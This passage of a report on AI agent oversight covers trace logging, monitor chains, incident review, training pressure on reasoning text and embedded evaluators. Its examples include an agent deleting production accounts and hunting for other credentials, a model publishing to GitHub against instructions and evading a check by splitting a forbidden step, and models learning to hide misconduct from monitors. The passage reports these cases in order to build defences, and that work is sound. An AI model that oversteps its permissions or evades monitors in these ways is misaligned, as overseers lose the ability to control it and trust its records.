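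*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that ordinary system logs are insufficient for high-risk work that people and AI do together, even if they include inputs, outputs and tool calls. It argues that many serious failures come from confusion about roles, delegation or oversight, so the log also needs to cover the interaction between people and the system. Such records can protect the people in them. An employee blamed for approving a harmful action may need the original prompt to show that it didn't mention the danger, and a rejected job applicant may need the log to challenge the decision. Deleting them early can benefit the company by destroying evidence against it.

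The case for keeping less is just as practical. Once a company deletes text, thieves can't steal it and managers can't reuse it for another purpose. Nearly all runs are harmless and reviewers will never open most of them, yet many contain information about people who never agreed to take part. Employees who know that the company stores every prompt for years may also switch to tools it doesn't monitor, leaving safety staff with a poorer record.

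Redaction, coded names and case-by-case access reduce this conflict but don't remove it. Searching for a kind of misconduct that nobody had anticipated requires the full text of runs that seemed ordinary at the time. Keeping all of it for a year would expose many people for the sake of a few investigations, so a short retention period is easier to defend for routine office work. For agents that can make payments, delete records or reach outside systems, the possible harm justifies keeping the text longer, even when no monitor has flagged the run.

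## An architecture that connects traces to safety review

Keeping the text of a risky run helps only if somebody reads it and can change the system. In the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents, the companies had records of the trouble weeks or months before they acted on them. A design for safety review therefore has to specify how data gets from each part to the next, and who notices when it stops arriving.

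### Seven links and their owners

The table shows the path of the data from an agent's action to a change in the system. No standard sets the delays, so those listed are suggestions for a company whose agents can alter production data, as in the test-accounts example.

| Link | Shared identifier | Owner | Permitted delay | Result if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harness to store | Trace and span identifiers | Records team | 5 seconds | The last actions before a crash are missing |
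| Gateway to second record | Tool call's identifier | Security team | None: the gateway writes its entry before it passes the call on | Nobody can check the harness's log |
| Comparison of the two records | Run and tool call identifiers | Security team | 5 minutes | False or missing entries go unnoticed |
| Store to monitors | Run and event identifiers | Monitoring team | 15 minutes after the run ends | Bad runs produce no flag |
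| Monitor to escalation record | Flag and case numbers | Duty reviewer | 15 minutes for high severity, otherwise a day | Correct flags go unread |
| Case to decision and stop | Case number and credential | A manager who can suspend credentials | 30 minutes for high severity | The agent keeps working while people discuss it |
| Case to change | Case number, attached to each new rule and test | The team that runs the faulty component | 1 week | The same fault returns |

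The identifiers let people trace a rule back to the events that led to it. Suppose an engineer asks next year why agents can't delete accounts in production. The permission rule has a case number, the case lists a flag, the flag links to a run and its events, and the tool call's identifier leads to the matching entry in the second record. If one team uses its own numbering, the engineer can't trace the rule past that team's records.

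The people at the receiving end of each link are responsible for it, because a sender often can't tell that its messages have stopped arriving. The security team should also be separate from the engineers who build the harness, or the second record will not be independent.

When a link fails, the company can stop the agent or let it continue and raise an alert. The gateway should refuse any deletion, payment or other hard-to-undo action that it can't record. Refusing calls during a logging outage will stop some useful work, so an alert is enough for file searches and drafts.

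OpenAI has built a similar chain since the Hugging Face intrusion. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, classifiers inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each token. They pass possible problems to automated investigators, which examine the tool actions, any available reasoning and the whole sequence of events. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern arising, and expects its safety, security and research teams to pause the activity if an agent has probably crossed a critical security boundary. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that the system adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it monitors.

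### The test-accounts case from flag to closure

At 09:14 the monitor flagged the run in which cleanup-2 deleted 214 accounts from production, and the duty reviewer took up case 88. The case number gave the reviewer access to the text of that run and of run 412, which had written the misleading note. The database log also showed 214 deletions under the db-maintenance credential, so the reviewer did not have to rely on the harness to know the size of the damage.

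Engineers then replayed the run and found, as described earlier, that removing the note prevented most of the deletions. But the agent still occasionally deleted accounts even when the note identified db-2 as production. Some other error could also lead a future agent to the same database with the same permission to delete.

The database team therefore replaced db-maintenance with two narrower credentials. Agents now receive one that can read and delete accounts only in the test database. The other works in production, but only with a grant from the authorization server that specifies the filter and the number of accounts.

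The team added a test for the permission and another for the agent's behaviour. The permission test uses the agents' credential to request a deletion from a copy of production, and passes only if the request is refused. It takes a second, so it can run whenever somebody changes a credential. The behaviour test restores the run to the point before the agent read the note and lets it continue on copies of the databases. This uses more resources, so it runs only when the model, instructions or tools change.

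Suppose the agent tries to delete production accounts in 44 of 60 replays, and the database refuses every attempt. In 41 of those runs the agent tells the user that it lacks permission, but in the other three it looks for another credential. The new permission works, but those three runs need a separate case. A test that stopped at the refusal would have missed them.

The engineers also run 20 ordinary clean-ups of the test database, because if the permission blocks legitimate work, someone will soon widen it again. Case 88 closes two days after the deletion. Its record links to the database's refusals, both sets of test results, and the versions of the credential, model and instructions that the engineers tested.

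### What else a review should change

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a full cycle of this kind with a real model. The model, built to work alone for very long periods, behaved in ways that existing tests had not revealed. In one run, the user had told it to post its results only to an internal chat service, but the benchmark's instructions called for publication on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. The model got past its restrictions and published there. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen the method and used it. In another run, the model evaded a check on individual actions by splitting a forbidden step into parts. It explained what it was doing to the user and in its reasoning text.

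OpenAI paused internal access and turned the incidents into tests. It trained the model to remember instructions better over long runs, and added a monitor that reads the whole run so far and can pause the run until the user reviews it. Then it replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehavior. OpenAI judged that what they missed was low in severity, and restored limited access.

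This is a good model for deployment decisions, because access depended on the result of a test. The evidence that the safeguards work is weaker, because OpenAI gives no counts and notes that a replayed model may not repeat its original misconduct. The test also used the kind of failures that had shaped the safeguards, so it could not reveal a gap in coverage like the one behind the Hugging Face intrusion.

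One of the low-severity misses was a command that would have stopped every process the agent was allowed to stop on its machine if it had not timed out. A case record should rate possible harm separately from actual harm. Otherwise, reviewers may give low priority to a dangerous action that failed by luck.

Companies should also use confirmed cases to test their monitors. They can save these cases, along with harmless runs that earlier monitors wrongly flagged, and try each new version on both before switching to it. Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic occasionally updates the filters in its review process without measuring how many real cases the new version would miss.

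When agents do well, review can support wider permissions. Jarmak recommends widening an agent's authority one step at a time within a defined class of action, using only evidence from that class. A thousand correct deletions from a test database would count towards letting the agent delete there without approval, but not towards letting it delete from production.

Some companies write a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Each claim should link to the evidence that supports it and to any case that contradicts it. If the company in the example had claimed that agents could not delete production data without approval, case 88 would have disproved the claim, and the company would have had to withdraw it until the new credential was in place.

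Finally, the reviewer should decide whom to tell. After its agents posted on an outside website, OpenAI said it had treated the behaviour as a research matter rather than a security one, according to the technology news site SiliconANGLE. OpenAI had usually reported such findings in research publications. These can appear months later and may never reach the owner of the affected system, so every confirmed case needs a recorded decision on whether to notify outsiders, even if the decision is not to.

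### Keeping reasoning text out of training

If a developer trains on flagged runs by penalising the model whenever a monitor finds misconduct in its reasoning, the model can avoid the penalty either by no longer misbehaving or by misbehaving without writing about it. Because the penalty depends on what the model wrote, training rewards both equally. thezvi's *The Most Forbidden Technique* quotes OpenAI's 2025 recommendation against putting strong training pressure directly on the reasoning text of its most advanced models.

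OpenAI later discovered it had done a little of this by accident. In reinforcement learning, a grader, often another language model, scores each attempt at a task, which helps set the reward. OpenAI built software to detect graders that could see reasoning text, searched its past training runs and found some that had affected recent models. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* assesses the company's account. The affected grader scored 1.5% of attempts for GPT-5.4 Thinking, the model OpenAI used to monitor its coding agents.

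OpenAI concluded that serious damage was unlikely. Graders' access to the reasoning had no easily measured effect on their scores, and the models' monitorability stayed fairly constant during the affected training. OpenAI also repeated the training of another model, GPT-5.4 Instant, and found no effect on its monitorability score. In separate experiments, it deliberately put pressure on reasoning text, usually in more attempts than were affected in any released model, and the properties it measured did not change substantially.

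Redwood Research mostly agrees, and estimates that this evidence removes about 80% of the extra concern the accident would otherwise justify. The remaining doubt is about rare statements. Suppose the model mentioned a goal of gaining power in 0.1% of the affected attempts, and the grader marked down only those. The share of all attempts affected would be

1.5% × 0.1% = 0.0015%

or 15 in a million. (The review gives a figure ten times higher, apparently a slip.) The average scores would hardly move, but over a very large training run the model might still learn to leave such statements out. Redwood Research puts the chance that the training suppressed signs of this kind at perhaps 3%. Outsiders can't calculate it properly because OpenAI keeps the scale of its training secret.

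Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that an error at Anthropic exposed about 8% of reasoning texts to the reward calculation for Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic had already found a smaller exposure in the training of Opus 4.6. The second error was a repeat case in the terms used here, and a test added after the first might have caught it.

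A company can reduce the risk by denying its training software access to reasoning text and monitor verdicts in the trace store. It can check this by planting a distinctive phrase in some reasoning text and confirming that no grader receives it. It should also reserve at least one monitor that is not used for training or for choosing between models. A company that trains ten versions and releases the one with the fewest flags may be selecting the version that hides misconduct best.

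These precautions do not guarantee that reasoning text stays informative. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) points to other possible causes of less informative reasoning, including that one model produces both the reasoning and the answer that earns the reward. Training that changes how the model writes its answers can therefore change how it writes its reasoning. Developers can look for such changes with the test data and code from OpenAI's evaluations, which Guan, Wang and colleagues released in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (2026).

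A more optimistic view is that the training method described earlier, which rewards reasoning that is informative about the output, can keep models monitorable under pressure. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) analyses how far this reward serves a monitor's needs. Let *X* be the prompt, *Z* the reasoning, *O* the output and *Y* a property of the output, such as whether the agent cheated. If *I* measures how much one of these reveals about another, then

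*I*(*O*; *Z* | *X*) = *I*(*Y*; *Z* | *X*) + *I*(*O*; *Z* | *X*, *Y*)

The training raises the quantity on the left. A monitor relies on the first term on the right, but the entire increase could be in the second, which covers details of the output unrelated to cheating. The paper's argument that monitorability can't get worse assumes that training never removes relevant information from the reasoning. That assumption might fail if a model is under pressure to hide something.

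### Testing the whole chain

A chain of good components can still miss many cases. Let *c* be the share of bad runs that a monitor reads, *d* the share of those that it flags, *f* the share of correct flags that survive automatic filtering, and *r* the share of the survivors that a person recognises as real. The share of bad runs that the whole chain catches is

*c* × *d* × *f* × *r*

With values of 95%, 90%, 90% and 80%, the result is 62%. A monitor that flagged every bad run it read would raise the result only to 68%.

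To measure this figure directly, staff can plant known bad runs and keep a list that the reviewers can't see. If the chain catches 31 of 50, the estimate is again 62%, with a 95% interval of about 47% to 75%. Recording where the chain lost each of the other 19 is more useful than the total. If three never reached a monitor, five produced no flag, the filter discarded four, and human reviewers dismissed seven, the company should start by giving the reviewers more time or better evidence.

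Engineers should also test the system by deliberately losing records. They can make a tool server drop the trace identifier, block the store for ten minutes, or delete an entry from a copy of the event log. The system passes if it reports the gap within the permitted delay and identifies the affected runs. A crash is riskiest after an action takes effect but before the software has recorded it. A payment agent that restarted at that moment could pay the same invoice twice. Jarmak describes tests that kill a process at five points in its work, including between the action and its record, and check whether the replacement process repeats the action.

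Timed drills measure how long people take to respond. In the accounts case, the reviewer took up the flag after 17 minutes, two more than the table allows. The longest delay came between the start of the review and the suspension of the credential. The same was true when OpenAI's agent reached an outside chatbot. A drill should therefore continue until someone has stopped a test agent, not just until someone answers the alert. Some drills should take place at night or when the usual owner is away, to check whether anyone else knows how to suspend the credential.

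### Embedded evaluators

A company that tests its own chain also chooses the planted cases and decides which results to publish. In September 2026 Charnock and colleagues proposed embedded assessments, in which independent evaluators work inside an AI company with access similar to that of its own risk assessors. The evaluators would examine monitoring, agents' permissions and the models' alignment, meaning whether the models pursue the goals their developers intend. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has committed to ongoing access of this kind, and OpenAI's Sam Altman to employee-like access for evaluators.

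METR's three-week pilot at Anthropic showed why such access matters. Changing one setting made Anthropic's software misclassify an agent's traffic, so the monitors were much less likely to read it. METR thought this flaw would be very hard to find without knowing Anthropic's systems. It also found a bug that had left sub-agents' calls unmonitored, and Anthropic fixed it within a day.

The money and staff time required are a serious objection. METR's investigation at OpenAI grew from two days on site to six, and its AI-assisted analysis used about $400,000 of computing credits. Few organisations have the skills for this work, so each assessment takes staff away from other research. Standard contracts and a company liaison would help, but Charnock and colleagues want assessments to run continuously, because findings go out of date as systems change. There is a precedent in nuclear power, where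 the US regulator stations at least two resident inspectors at each plant. Long stays can also make evaluators too friendly with the staff they assess, so colleagues who work elsewhere should check their findings.

Companies can reduce confidentiality risks by issuing their own laptops to evaluators, forbidding copies off site, and requiring a waiting period before an evaluator joins a competitor. Legal exposure is harder to remove. A US court once ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach, and a company may fear that a court would also order it to hand over an evaluator's notes.

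The strongest reason for secrecy is that a detailed report could show attackers which activity isn't monitored. The report could also end up in future models' training data. Charnock and colleagues would let companies redact sensitive details, but not findings that are merely unfavourable, and would have evaluators state whether a redaction affects their conclusions. They want a detailed public report at least every quarter. Their proposal is reasonable, but it depends on companies redacting sparingly. Anthropic's heavy redactions to METR's October assessment show that companies may not. A fair compromise is to delay details of a weakness until the company has fixed it, but publish overall miss rates and response times immediately.

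### Apollo Research's reporting measures

In November 2026, Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo Research proposed measures that companies could report without describing how their monitors work. Two concern the review of agents' work: the share of planted flaws that both monitors and people miss, and the total time from an agent's action to an adequate fix, including flagging and review. A US government task force would develop the standard. Companies could then report their figures publicly, or confidentially to the authorities, and outsiders would check them.

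US law already requires clinical laboratories to test planted samples, whose contents the regulator knows and the laboratory doesn't, or face sanctions. Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge that reviewers who suspect a test may work harder than usual, so the results of planted cases probably overstate how often reviewers catch real flaws. A company could also plant flaws that are easy to find, which is a good reason for outsiders to write the cases.

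Companies should report response time together with the rate of missed flaws. Response time includes only problems that a monitor flagged, so a company could improve it by flagging fewer problems, which would raise the rate of missed flaws.

Apollo Research also proposes that companies list the decisions they reserve for people, such as whether to deploy a model or weaken its oversight, and disclose every time an agent made one anyway. Staff would check that people use their own judgement by planting flawed proposals from agents and counting how many the people reject. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which, 86% of the time, people chose the option their agent had secretly been told to favour. They don't give the rate for people without such an agent, so the size of its influence is unclear.

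### What a small team can leave out

A team of four people whose agents complete 200 runs a day doesn't need most of this architecture, including Merkle trees, public blockchains, monitors that read internal activity and resident evaluators. At 2 MB a run, a year of full text takes less than 150 GB, so the team has no reason to sample traces, though it should still delete private text on schedule. If ten runs a day change production data and each takes ten minutes to read, one person can review all of them in under two hours.

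The team still needs a second record of important actions, but it may not have to build one, because many databases, payment services and email providers can keep their own logs. The team should turn these on and make sure the agent's credentials can't edit them. A spreadsheet is enough for escalation records if every row has the run's identifier, the decision, the person who made it and evidence of the result. Someone other than the agent's developer should close each case.

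At least two people must know how to stop the agent, and they should practise doing it. Planting one case a month will show whether flags still reach a person, though it won't give a precise detection rate. Before doing any of this, the team should give the agent narrow credentials, because they limit the damage even when nobody is reading the log.
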